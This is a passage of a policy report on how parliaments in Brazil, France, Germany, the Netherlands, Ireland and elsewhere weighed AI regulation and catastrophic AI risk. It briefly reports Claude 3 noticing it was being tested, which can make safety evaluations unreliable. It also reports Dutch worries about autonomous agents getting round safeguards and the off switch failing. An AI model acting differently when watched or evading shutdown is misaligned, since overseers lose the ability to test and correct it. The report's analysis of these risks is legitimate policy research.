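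The dissertation's method finds recurring themes and can miss isolated remarks. The transcripts run to about 1.4 million characters, so a witness could have discussed superintelligence for two minutes without affecting the results. The five groups are good evidence that nobody debated human extinction at length, but weaker evidence that nobody mentioned it.

Gomes counted 104 speakers, only 14 of them members of parliament. Senate minutes list 11 senators as absent from the hearing of 26 October 2023 on the central questions of regulation, so very few would have heard a guest raise an unfamiliar danger that day.

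Indigenous people, Black people, workers and artists were also underrepresented, with only 4.8% of the speakers between them, which Gomes regards as a democratic failing. The rapporteur's drafts dealt with discrimination anyway, so a subject can get into a bill without its own advocates at a hearing. But many lawyers and civil-society groups already worked on discrimination and could raise it even if the people directly affected weren't invited, whereas catastrophic risk seems to have had no similar groups to raise it.

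### What senators negotiated over

The famous singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat testified in favor of copyright protections on 3 July 2024, alongside associations of children's writers and dubbing artists. Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais* reports that another group of artists went to see Pacheco on the day of the final vote. The copyright rules stayed in the Senate's text.

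The digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil supported the draft of 28 November in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), but complained that the draft had weakened workers' rights and the constitutional promise of protection from automation. The group was also extremely worried by pressure from powerful industries, though it did not identify which company or association had asked for which change. The CNI was only one of the bill's opponents, and Brasil de Fato also named Google and Meta.

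The last big concession was about disinformation. On 3 December, government and opposition members challenged parts of the text, and the rapporteur gave them 48 hours to respond, according to Congresso em Foco. The two sides disagreed over passages that would have required AI systems to respect the integrity of information. The rapporteur removed some of the disputed wording, and both sides then let the bill through committee with a symbolic vote, Brasil de Fato reported. The Senate's text also excludes online content moderation from the law.

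Platforms and right-wing senators had strong views on disinformation rules, as musicians did on royalties. These disputes took up far more of the reported bargaining than any danger from frontier models. A subject gets into the final negotiations when somebody stands to lose money, rights or votes over it. The bill's duties on systemic risk might have attracted more lobbying if they had included a power to block a model's release.

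The following year, the Senate heard a forecast with a specific date, but it was about jobs. At a human rights committee hearing, the chair, Paulo Paim, cited an estimate that 400 to 800 million people would change occupation by 2030 (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2025).

### The Chamber of Deputies, 2025 to 2026

The Chamber gave the bill to a special committee, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The committee held 12 hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). One member said in Correio Braziliense's *País segue na retaguarda da IA* (2025) that generative AI had completely changed how people saw the subject since the discussions began. That point is fair for the jurists' report, but ChatGPT had been out for five months when Pacheco introduced his bill.

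In August 2025 Ribeiro planned to keep the Senate's risk classes, add tax incentives for data centres and hold a vote by the end of the year (Telesíntese's *Relator do PL da IA quer incorporar o ReData e votar texto* (2025)). He had not presented a report by then.

By May 2026 the bill's rapporteur had changed his mind about the risk classes. Folha de Pernambuco's *Relator do projeto de IA propõe deixar classificação de risco de sistemas* reports that he intended to take them out of the bill and leave classification to regulators. He argued that a new technology might be high-risk at first but much less so once people had tested it and controlled the danger.

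Conversely, users can find a dangerous ability in a model that seemed harmless at release. A regulator could respond to either discovery faster than Congress could amend a list. Bengio had recommended a similar division of work in Canada, but with some duties that applied immediately. Ribeiro's plan might leave companies with few firm duties until regulators had finished their lists.

It is also unclear what would happen to the bans. Ribeiro's reported explanation was about high-risk systems and makes little sense for autonomous weapons or child abuse material, which testing would not make acceptable. He had filed no draft by early November, so his remarks only state his intent and don't settle what he would do with the rules on systemic risk. The copyright chapter may also be in doubt. Reimont, a Workers' Party deputy, wrote to Ribeiro after hearing repeated reports that some members wanted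 to remove the chapter, according to Brasil 247's *Reimont defende direitos autorais na regulamentação da IA*.

On 28 May 2026 Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, said Parliament could not delay the debate any longer and that he expected Ribeiro's report on 9 June (TNOnline, *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta; expectativa é apresentar o relatório*). On 9 June he postponed the vote, saying that the text was still being written and that he first needed to talk to the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). In July the Chamber postponed the bill until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). Meanwhile, companies had to follow the electoral court's strict rules on AI.

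The Rio Times reported that on 5 November the committee was still waiting for Ribeiro's opinion and had not set a date for a vote. Members had attached about 40 related bills by then. On 3 December the Chamber passed a different technology bill by 311 votes to 160. According to The Rio Times' *Brazil Lower House Passes Big Tech Rules* (2026), that bill would let the competition authority name large platforms as "agents of systemic relevance". The phrase refers to their market power, not to the systemic risk of AI models.

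If the Chamber changes the AI bill, as Ribeiro intends, the Senate will have to consider it again. Most of the Senate's version would take effect 730 days after publication, so even if Brazil published that text on the last day of 2026, most of the duties would not apply to developers until the end of 2028.

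## Reports by parliamentary technology assessment offices

Technology assessment offices can question many specialists and compare their answers before reporting to members, which a committee can rarely do in a two-hour hearing. Fifteen offices, nearly all European, contributed to a joint report on generative AI in October 2023. France's office later devoted about 11 pages to AGI and human extinction. It called the risk of extinction very hypothetical and made no specific recommendations for preventing it.

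### Who chooses the subject and who writes

On 10 February 2023, the German Bundestag's research committee ordered a study of ChatGPT, according to *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems* by TAB, the Bundestag's technology assessment office. TAB researcher Steffen Albrecht wrote the study.

In France, members of parliament write the reports of the technology assessment office, OPECST. The office has 18 deputies and 18 senators, and its presidency alternates between the two chambers (OPECST, 2024). The leaders of both chambers asked it in July 2023 to study new developments in AI. At the meeting where members discussed the resulting report, the office's president, Stéphane Piednoir, called such a joint request rare (OPECST, *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »*, 2024).

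OPECST appointed two deputies and two senators from four political tendencies. They held hearings, travelled to places such as San Francisco and the Netherlands, and compared France's AI strategy with those of 17 other countries. Piednoir said the office had to seek the broadest possible scientific consensus and keep party politics out of its work.

Members have good reasons to trust a report like this more than a single witness. Yoshua Bengio could tell Canadian MPs what worried him without having to answer Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI and a well-known sceptic, but the French rapporteurs spoke to both men. Politicians who disagree about most things also had to sign the same text.

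Leading researchers disagree about catastrophic risk, so a search for consensus tends to produce a mild conclusion, however large the danger is. The rapporteurs also decide which experts to group together and whose evidence to call scientific.

### A German study and the debate it shaped

*ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht 2023) covers the basics of language models, their potential uses and their possible effects. Albrecht published the study on 21 April, ten weeks after the committee asked for it. Members chose the subject before the pause letter of March 2023, and the study came out more than five weeks before the statement on extinction.

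The study shaped one debate. TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023) describes the study as the basis for the committee's public discussion of ChatGPT with invited experts on 26 April, five days after publication. The connection is easy to trace because the same committee had ordered the study. This is evidence that an office can influence what members discuss, but not that the study changed a bill.

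### The joint report of October 2023

The offices belong to a European network called EPTA, which published *Generative Artificial Intelligence. Opportunities, Risks and Policy Challenges* on 7 October 2023, two days before a conference in Barcelona. The Catalan parliament's scientific advisory board, which held the network's presidency, initiated the report. Editors from Catalonia, Denmark, Germany and Norway combined the contributions.

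The network also asked members of its parliaments six questions about their first associations with generative AI, its connection with democracy, the policy areas and jobs it would affect, any debates held or planned, and what they needed to know.

Most members described AI as a tool with opportunities and risks. They worried about disinformation, bias and the security of health data. They could have named weapons or loss of control when asked about policy areas, but neither appears in the summary of their answers.

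EPTA wrote that its members' work had to fit legislators' needs to be useful, but legislators rely on these offices to tell them which developments matter. An unfamiliar danger can easily go unmentioned if each side waits for the other to raise it.

The editors were mainly concerned that language models produce text that is plausible but not necessarily true, that nobody can properly explain their output, and that a few companies own most of them. They wrote that part of the public wrongly believed these systems were acquiring human-like intelligence, and that scientists had warned against this belief. The Catalan office said the models had "very shallow reasoning capabilities" and no common sense. That was a fair description of many chatbots in 2023, but later models may not have the same weaknesses.

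EPTA's editors came closest to discussing loss of control when they wrote about hospitals and offices. They feared that AI might speed up work so much that a doctor would no longer have time for human judgement, or that nobody could meaningfully oversee a process. Good Ancestors made a similar argument to New South Wales in the same month, using its example of a chess player whose AI adviser becomes too good to check.

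EPTA's summary gives the main concerns of several national offices:

- The Dutch Rathenau Instituut wrote about work and expected both good and bad effects.
- The Norwegian Board of Technology planned to involve citizens and affected groups in drafting advice to members over the next three years.
- The Swiss contribution, on democracy, pointed to the gap between the speed of AI and the time a country needs to adopt measures against its risks.
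- STOA, the European Parliament's panel on science and technology, asked what risks general-purpose AI posed and what rules it needed.

The Swiss point also supports the case Bengio made in Canada for legislating early.

STOA brought AI experts, policymakers and civil society together for a workshop on 7 November 2023, less than a week after the Bletchley summit (García Higuera, 2023, *Generative AI*). Negotiators were then deciding how the EU's AI Act should treat general-purpose models.

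Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI research, gave the opening speech at the Barcelona conference, according to TAB's *International Conference on opportunities and risks of generative artificial intelligence* (2023). The German delegation included Kai Gehring, who chaired the Bundestag's research committee. France's rapporteurs later cited Marcus's view that language models were heading for a wall.

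In Austria, the Academy of Sciences' technology assessment institute briefed parliament on generative AI in May 2023 and updated the briefing in November 2024. ÖAW-ITA (2023) mentioned fantasies of machines hostile to people and said research was still a long way from anything of the kind. But machines can cause trouble without being hostile, as the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics site showed, so how far research is from hostile machines is a poor measure of the danger.

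### Eleven pages on extinction in the French report

*ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024) is more than 270 pages long and discusses AGI and existential risk on pages 171 to 182. Alexandre Sabatou is a deputy, and Patrick Chaize and Corinne Narassiguin are senators. The fourth rapporteur, Huguette Tiegna, lost her seat in July 2024 and could not sign the report.

They treated extinction as the last of three steps. They considered AGI possible but not at all certain. They thought the "singularity", at which AI would surpass people in every ability, was less likely than AGI, and an existential risk arising from the singularity was less likely still.

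This ordering is correct if each step requires the one before it, but it says nothing about the size of the final risk. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving, AGI leads to the singularity half the time, and the singularity ends in catastrophe one time in five. (These numbers are only an illustration, as the rapporteurs gave none.) The chance of all three is then:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06

Most people would find a 6% chance of human extinction alarming, even though it is only a tenth of the chance of AGI. The three steps also leave out misuse, since somebody could use an AI well short of AGI to help make a pathogen.

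The rapporteurs' view on timelines is less clear. They wrote that no rational analysis justified predicting AGI in the short or medium term, as Elon Musk and Sam Altman had done. On the next page, they wrote that AGI was fairly probable under the "scaling laws" hypothesis that models keep improving as developers use more computing power and data. But they called this hypothesis a conjecture and said progress might stall. They gave no date or probability of their own.

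They sorted the experts into three groups:

| Rapporteurs' label | People named | Position | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techno-pessimists | Nick Bostrom, Elon Musk, Laurent Alexandre, Siméon Campos | AI is an existential risk, so pause research or enhance people | About five pages |
| Moderate pessimists | Yoshua Bengio | AGI may or may not arrive, so take precautions | Less than a page |
| Techno-optimists | Yann LeCun | Current methods are far from AGI, so deal with tangible problems | Less than a page |

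The rapporteurs devoted much of their discussion of the techno-pessimists to transhumanism, a movement to improve human beings through technology, and traced its history back to Dante. They argued that people who warned of extinction often wanted to merge humans with machines, as Musk does with his brain implants, and concluded that this pessimism was based on transhumanist beliefs rather than science.

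The transhumanist label fits some of the group better than others. Alexandre, an entrepreneur and essayist, told the rapporteurs that humanity would probably respond to AGI by enhancing its own brains. Campos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, told them AI would probably be the cause of his death, but he also showed them a projection to 2032 of the computing power behind future models, which has nothing to do with transhumanism. The rapporteurs reproduced his chart in their discussion of scaling and grouped him with the transhumanists a few pages later.

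Bengio told the rapporteurs he was "agnostic" about AGI, and used the same word with Canadian senators in 2026. Sabatou and colleagues fairly summarised the moderate case, which is that nobody in 2017 had foreseen what ChatGPT could do in 2024, and that AGI's consequences would be so large that governments should prepare for it even though it may never arrive.

They accepted that this position had a better scientific basis than the techno-pessimists' but objected that it still assumed an existential risk. They added that some people thought it too cautious because the risks were unlikely to materialise. They didn't say which of Bengio's arguments was wrong or how anybody had worked out that the risks were unlikely.

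### The French recommendations

The rapporteurs made 18 recommendations, five of them for the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The first was that the summit should abandon the "exclusively" risk-focused approach that Sabatou said had prevailed since the British summit of 2023. They also wanted UN-led global AI governance, a French or European AI industry, more training, and copyright reform.

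No recommendation called for testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities or preparing for a loss of control. The closest was a proposal to renew Confiance.ai, a research programme that helped industrial companies build trustworthy AI into their processes. Sabatou and colleagues considered the programme, which cost €3.75 million a year, cheap and effective.

The report probably had little influence on the Paris summit's broad agenda. President Macron had already chosen five themes before the rapporteurs presented their findings on 28 November 2024: AI in the public interest, the future of work, culture, trustworthy AI and global governance. The rapporteurs mainly wanted to add education and digital sovereignty.

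At that meeting, Piednoir asked whether a moratorium was a good idea. Narassiguin called it "totally illusory", because any company on the planet could invest in AI. She also accused Musk of asking for a pause to slow his rivals while he invested heavily to catch up.

Her practical objection is stronger against a ban on all AI than against the pause that campaigners had requested, because few companies could afford to train a system more powerful than GPT-4. Governments would still have needed China and the United States to agree. Senator Daniel Salmon pointed out that societies had managed to set limits on genetics.

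Joël Bruneau, a deputy, came closer to the problem of control. He said people had always kept control of their tools, whereas AI might come to command itself, and asked whether it was still a tool. He also asked about electricity, and Chaize answered only the second question.

### Was the evidence too thin?

Sabatou and colleagues wrote that nobody could say with certainty that the existential risk from AI existed. They were right, but nobody could be certain that the risk was small either. Such thin evidence supports only a modest conclusion, yet the rapporteurs rather confidently dismissed techno-pessimism as belief.

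OPECST thought the subject deserved attention because specialists were worried about it. It treated the evidence as strong enough to justify a chapter but too weak to support a recommendation. This distinction would be reasonable if the only possible responses were drastic, such as a moratorium. It is less convincing for modest measures such as testing models, which would have produced some of the missing evidence.

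The rapporteurs' choice of sources also obscured some dangers. For malicious uses of generative AI, they relied on a Google study based on real-world data. Their table lists ten tactics, including impersonation, sexual deepfakes and forged documents, and none involves weapons. A list compiled from past incidents omits any misuse that hasn't happened yet, however serious it would be.

They also mentioned that Anthropic's Claude 3 had remarked, unprompted, that someone seemed to be testing it, and took this as a possible sign that the model could reflect on its own thinking. They didn't draw the more practical conclusion that Bengio later gave Canadian senators, that such behaviour makes safety tests unreliable. Newer laboratory evidence of this kind strengthens the case for testing and monitoring but doesn't provide a reliable estimate of the chance of extinction.

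### Do language models lead to AGI?

LeCun had told the French rapporteurs that AI was still very far from having common sense, understanding time and the physical world, or being able to plan complex tasks or pursue its own goals. He thought AGI was possible in the long run but that the design behind ChatGPT didn't bring AGI much closer. The rapporteurs also cited press reports from November 2024 that OpenAI's next model was improving much less than earlier ones had.

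OPECST returned to the subject 16 months later, at a hearing recorded in *Audition publique sur « Où va l'IA ? »* (2026). Piednoir said some developments were arriving faster than the office had imagined. Sabatou recalled that LeCun had compared AI research to digging until you hit granite, while Bengio had thought AGI might come very quickly. Sabatou noted that most performance tests now showed exponential progress and asked whether it would level off.

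Patrick Pérez, who runs the research laboratory Kyutai, said that in some fields language models had gone from primary-school to university level within a year. He said this was because developers had taught models to take their time and break hard questions into simpler ones, and had let them use calculators and other software.

His explanation shows how the reports of a slowdown could have been accurate but misleading. Making models bigger may have brought smaller gains in 2024, but developers found other ways to improve them, so the expectation of an early plateau looks much weaker.

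LeCun's claim about AGI remains unresolved. Raja Chatila, a robotics researcher on the office's scientific council, told the hearing that so-called reasoning models produced only an illusion of reasoning. Jean Ponce, a computer scientist who has worked with LeCun, described the alternative LeCun is pursuing, known as a "world model". It learns a simplified picture of how its surroundings change, such as how a stone falls, whereas a language model learns to predict the raw data. Ponce said researchers had used world models for relatively simple robotics tasks but had not yet shown that the models could fulfil their promise.

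If LeCun is right, AGI may take longer or need a new invention. But an AI agent can break into a computer system whether or not its reasoning is genuine, so his argument is better evidence against short AGI timelines than against catastrophic misuse.

### Present harms and company motives

The rapporteurs liked the techno-optimists' focus on tangible problems because it lent itself to practical rules. Their own report shows that members could consider both these problems and the risks of AGI, since it covered health, jobs, education and copyright at length and also included 11 pages on AGI. Some precautions also help against both kinds of harm. The rapporteurs passed on advice from France's cybersecurity agency about protecting a model's parameters from theft, which would help against ordinary criminals and anyone who wanted a powerful model without its safeguards.

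The suspicion that companies profit from the alarm came partly from Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a professor who gave evidence to the rapporteurs. He accused technology companies of a double discourse, warning about AI while selling related products. His main example was Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, whose implants would supposedly help people keep up with AI. He also accused IBM of signing a contract to develop facial recognition for the United Kingdom after giving up research on it for ethical reasons.

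These are good reasons to distrust Musk's motives, but Bengio signed the same pause letter and wasn't selling implants. The IBM example also supports regulation, because if companies abandon their promises when offered a contract, a parliament has more reason to make safety duties binding.

### Loss of control at the 2026 hearing

Chatila told OPECST in April 2026 that the statistical nature of AI systems could lead to disastrous errors. He said people proposed human control as the answer, but he wondered whether it would always be possible. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria, France's computer science research institute, said AI agents raised many questions about cybersecurity, loss of control and regulation. Neither of them gave a date or mentioned extinction.

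Pérez also described AI systems that generate training data for other AI systems, and considered this progress. Three weeks earlier, Bengio had warned Canadian senators about AI that designs its own successors, a more ambitious version of the same idea.

The office had also invited a speaker named Grimonpont to present work on AI safety and security, which Chatila called very important. The focus in Germany has also shifted from chatbots, and EPTA lists a newer project there on the potential and risks of AI agents.

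## Other parliaments: Ireland, the Netherlands, Taiwan and New Zealand

In 2024 Dutch members of parliament questioned their government about AGI and loss of control, and four of them asked for an international strategy against dangerous autonomous systems. The government was still working on the strategy in December 2025. Ireland's parliament set up a joint committee on AI in 2025, but catastrophic risk was not a main theme of its first report.

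Ireland and the Netherlands are in the EU, so their parliaments have less to decide about frontier models than Canada's or South Korea's. The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on the largest models, and national laws mostly settle who supervises other uses of AI. Dutch and Irish members can press ministers on diplomacy, research and their position in Brussels, but have little chance of imposing legal duties on frontier developers.

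### Dutch members before and after ChatGPT's arrival in politics

The Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, held a short debate on AI on 28 March 2023, six days after the pause letter came out. Nobody mentioned the letter, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023). Rajkowski, of the liberal VVD, was alarmed by chatbots that had said they wanted to be human, and by a newspaper report about a Belgian who had killed himself after talking to a chatbot.

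Van Weerdenburg, of the right-wing PVV, asked whether users had prompted the chatbots to talk like that. She told members not to pretend that AI could already think for itself, though she accepted that it might one day. Her objection was a good one, and it applies equally to the chatbot that Milan Uhrík described to the European Parliament that June.

She still wanted the government to move faster, and proposed an AI coordination centre that an official advisory council had recommended. The economy minister, Adriaansens, advised members to vote against it because ministries and regulators were already working together. She was happy with a request from Dekker-Abdulaziz, of the liberal D66, for a government-wide vision on generative AI. Ministers published that vision in January 2024.

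Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) also proposed a motion asking the government to look at how to encourage AI safety research, for example through the national research council. It passed unanimously, according to *AI existential risk and what to do about it*, Pakhuis de Zwijger's announcement of a public discussion where she was due to speak. But the motion described alignment as keeping AI in line with human norms and values, so a member who worried only about biased software could also vote for it. Two years later, both of the Japanese Diet's cabinet committees made a similar and equally broad request.

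The Existential Risk Observatory, which also sent a submission to the Australian Senate, livestreamed the discussion. The other speakers included Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute and Joep Meindertsma, a founder of the campaign group PauseAI. The announcement already mentioned the motion, so the event cannot have prompted it. One search found no paper from the Observatory to the Tweede Kamer, which is weak evidence that it never sent one.

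### Questions about AGI and existential threats

The digital affairs committee sent written questions about the government's vision on 16 February 2024. Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, replied on 27 June. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024) prints the questions and answers together. Four of the exchanges bear on advanced AI or on forecasts about it:

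| Party | What it raised | Government's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GroenLinks-PvdA (left) | Whether the Netherlands was developing a strategy for AGI | Monitor progress and rely on the AI Act's duties for the largest models |
| NSC (centre) | People losing their grip on AI, with effects up to an existential threat | The AI Act, the safety summits and talks at the United Nations |
| BBB (agrarian) | How much unwanted output would be acceptable, given that users can get round safeguards | No method is watertight, and an acceptable level is hard to set |
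| SP (socialist) | A warning from the AI professor Stuart Russell about enormous unemployment | Jobs will probably change more than disappear in the short and medium term |

GroenLinks-PvdA thought the vision was too vague about AGI. The government defined AGI as technology that can reason, plan and learn across many fields at or above human level. It said scientists agreed that nobody had built such a system yet but disagreed about whether and when anyone would, and it gave no date of its own.

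The Dutch government argued that if a model showed signs of AGI, its dangers could count as systemic risks under the AI Act, and the developer would have to assess and reduce them. This reading is reasonable, because a model as capable as a person would easily rank among the most advanced. But the act largely excludes models a company keeps for its own research. The government's answer in effect proposed only continued monitoring, and it did not explain what the government would do if a developer failed to control the risk.

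NSC, a new party, gave the fullest account of loss of control. Its members wrote that a crucial question was whether, and how soon, a highly adaptable general intelligence might emerge. In the bad scenarios they described, people would lose control of the technology, with consequences ranging from disruptive to existentially threatening. They acknowledged that there was no consensus on how likely this was, but said that a significant number of leading experts took the threat seriously.

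Their examples of "existential" risks were sabotage of infrastructure, mass surveillance and a collapse of trust in information. None of these would end humanity, and the members didn't describe how AI could cause extinction. They did ask for measures to limit the damage from future AI in the Netherlands, arguing that nobody could prevent every incident. France's parliamentary technology office recommended no such measures.

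Van Huffelen wrote that the government wanted the right balance between opportunities and risks, but she neither accepted nor disputed the existential scenario. She was pleased that some companies had kept a promise made at Bletchley to let safety institutes examine new models before release, and said the government was looking forward to the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The NSC members also noted that the Dutch semiconductor industry gave the country a unique position in the supply chain for advanced AI. They used this to ask about competitiveness and did not suggest controlling chips to limit dangerous AI, which Malo Bourgon did suggest in Canada the following year.

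The BBB's question about acceptable failures was also useful. A safeguard that fails once in a thousand attempts may be good enough to block insults but not instructions for making a pathogen. In 2024 the government replied only that the technology was changing too unpredictably to say what the limit should be. Under Europe's later code of practice, developers were to set such limits themselves.

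### Six Dijkstra and the off switch

While the committee was waiting for those answers, Six Dijkstra of NSC raised the subject in person on 22 April 2024. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2024), he told Van Huffelen that his party was worried mainly about the next generations of AI, meaning autonomous agents that learn by themselves, are built into everyday systems and can get round their safeguards. He asked what anyone could do once the big red off switch stopped working.

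He gave no date for any of this. His most specific evidence was research in which GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a set of software vulnerabilities when given written descriptions of them, while earlier models could exploit none. GPT-4 therefore had the help of people who had already found the weaknesses. The result was still a good reason to expect faster attacks, and it supported his worry about malware that rewrites itself to avoid detection better than his worry about the off switch.

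He went on to discuss cameras at supermarket checkouts and young children's screen time, and two members interrupted him, one to ask about each topic. Neither signed his motion on AI, but the other three members present eventually did.

The first version came from Six Dijkstra, Ceder and Rajkowski (2024), in *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s*. On 14 May Six Dijkstra, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s*, submitted it again with the same wording and a fourth signature, from Kathmann of GroenLinks-PvdA. The motion mentioned the risk of people losing their grip on advanced autonomous systems, alongside cyber sabotage, surveillance and disinformation. It asked the government to:

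- identify how AI could threaten Dutch society and democracy, and which protective measures would suit the Netherlands
- write an international AI strategy for the diplomacy needed to counter the development and use of disruptive autonomous systems worldwide.

The second request goes well beyond preparing for accidents, since it would commit Dutch diplomats to discouraging the development of some systems. Its weakness is that the motion doesn't define "disruptive" by capability or training compute, so ministers could apply the word to killer drones, propaganda bots or a future AGI.

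By June the government was working on the motion, and it promised an international strategy in response. However, Dutch ministers can decline to carry out a motion. In the same written consultation, the VVD complained that ministers had refused to implement a motion from Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz on banning disruptive recommendation algorithms, although it had a broad majority.

On 12 December 2025, 19 months after the amended motion, the government told the Tweede Kamer in a letter that the international strategy was still in development. Ministers said the strategy would make their existing work more coherent and help them decide how ambitious to be. The letter also cited a December 2024 report on AI and national security by the intelligence and counterterrorism services, which partly overlapped with the motion's first request.

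### From limiting frontier AI to securing access to it

Members had also been asking for a permanent source of advice. In April 2024 Rajkowski asked why the government had taken no visible steps towards an AI advisory body. In June that year Van Huffelen was still exploring the options. On 29 September 2025, *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra* (2025) called for a council of independent experts and said the government had a "blind spot" on AI. A council that could choose its own subjects might have warned ministers about loss of control without waiting for a member to ask.

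In February 2026 the Christian Democrat Zwinkels asked whether the government shared experts' concerns about safety, privacy and human control in AI assistants that act on their own, and whether AI systems should make purchases by themselves (Zwinkels, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)*). According to the answer published by the Tweede Kamer, an assistant used in a high-risk area, such as grading pupils, would have to meet the AI Act's strict requirements. An assistant that causes damage during an ordinary task would probably not count as high-risk.

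The round-table hearings had more practical subjects. The *Position Paper rondetafelgesprek over toezicht en normuitleg AI*, written for a hearing on supervision, discussed how regulators could work together to keep AI reliable. In *Initiatief rondetafelgesprek / hoorzitting*, Martens-America proposed another hearing, held on 26 March 2026, on how the Netherlands could make the best use of AI's opportunities. KickstartAI (2026), a foundation set up by Ahold Delhaize, ING, KLM and the Dutch railways, told members that AI was not a race to be won and that organisations often failed to get past the early stages of using it. Speakers could have raised extinction at either hearing, but neither subject called for it.

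By June 2026, some Dutch MPs were more worried about losing access to frontier AI than about losing control of it. Klos and Dassen (2026), in *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen*, argued that the supply of such a strategic technology should not depend on other countries' decisions. They asked the government to take the lead in Europe on computing power, research and talent for developing frontier models.

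Their request and Six Dijkstra's are compatible, since Europe could build its own models and still support international limits. A country with a leading developer might have more influence over those limits, but it would also have a company to protect, as France did with Mistral in 2023.

### Ireland's joint committee on AI

Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas, received its first proposal for a specialist AI committee on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. That day its enterprise committee published a report on AI in the workplace that recommended a separate body to study AI's effects on the rest of society (Oireachtas, 2023). The new committee didn't meet until June 2025.

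Members expected the committee to cover a wide range of subjects. In a debate on 29 April 2025, a deputy who had worked in the AI industry welcomed the committee and called AI one of the biggest economic opportunities of the generation (Oireachtas, 2025). The deputy also mentioned social scoring in China, Israel's military use of technology and Iran's enforcement of its hijab law. These examples concern power and rights rather than loss of control.

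Malcolm Byrne, who chairs the committee, wrote in The Journal that it has nine deputies and five senators from across the parties. He argued that regulation and innovation complement each other. At the first meeting, Alan Smeaton and Susan Leavy of the Insight research centre and Ciarán Seoighe of Research Ireland answered questions for nearly two and a half hours. The subjects included health, sustainability, regulation, trust, the digital divide and education (Insight, 2025).

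Other witnesses were much more worried. In the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission's *AI poses threats to privacy, dignity, and equality if not properly regulated*, the chief commissioner, Liam Herrick, warned the committee against putting competitiveness ahead of rights. EDMO Ireland, which works on disinformation, argued that relying on opaque and flawed AI could weaken people's own reasoning and therefore democratic debate.

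The strongest warning came after the first report. In February 2026 Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin called generative AI a "major threat" to truth and democracy, according to the ADAPT Centre's *Generative AI Poses "Major Threat" to Democracy* (2026). She cited a deepfake that falsely showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the presidential election. Because the video had already circulated, members could judge its possible effect on the vote without relying on a forecast.

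The committee published its first interim report on 16 December 2025. It had held hearings in June, July, September, October and November, according to RTÉ. The report's 85 recommendations included making the committee permanent, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025). Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that the members also wanted a National AI Office by August 2026 to coordinate the government's approach, and a citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics.

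William Fry's *Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence Publishes 85 Recommendations* groups the contents of the committee's report under regulation, public engagement, effects on particular sectors and fundamental rights. The report could discuss frontier models under regulation, and a witness may have mentioned extinction at one of the seven public meetings behind it. The law firm's summary shows only that catastrophic risk wasn't one of the main themes, not whether members considered the subject and rejected it.

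The Oireachtas then had to consider a bill on how Ireland would regulate AI. A briefing for members, the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), noted in July 2026 that the joint committee examining the draft had not yet published its findings or the results of a public consultation. The researchers had also planned a detailed comparison with AI governance in other EU countries but ran out of time. Members therefore received the bill without two of the things most likely to help them spot a gap in it.

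### Taiwan and New Zealand

New Zealand's members can ask ministers how they have followed up the Bletchley Declaration, but Taiwan's legislators can't, because Taiwan isn't a signatory. This difference doesn't show what either parliament heard about frontier AI risk. The evidence would be in the committee record of Taiwan's basic law on AI and in New Zealand's select committee briefings, petitions and parliamentary questions. Without those records, nobody can place either parliament on the scale of uptake or conclude that it was silent.
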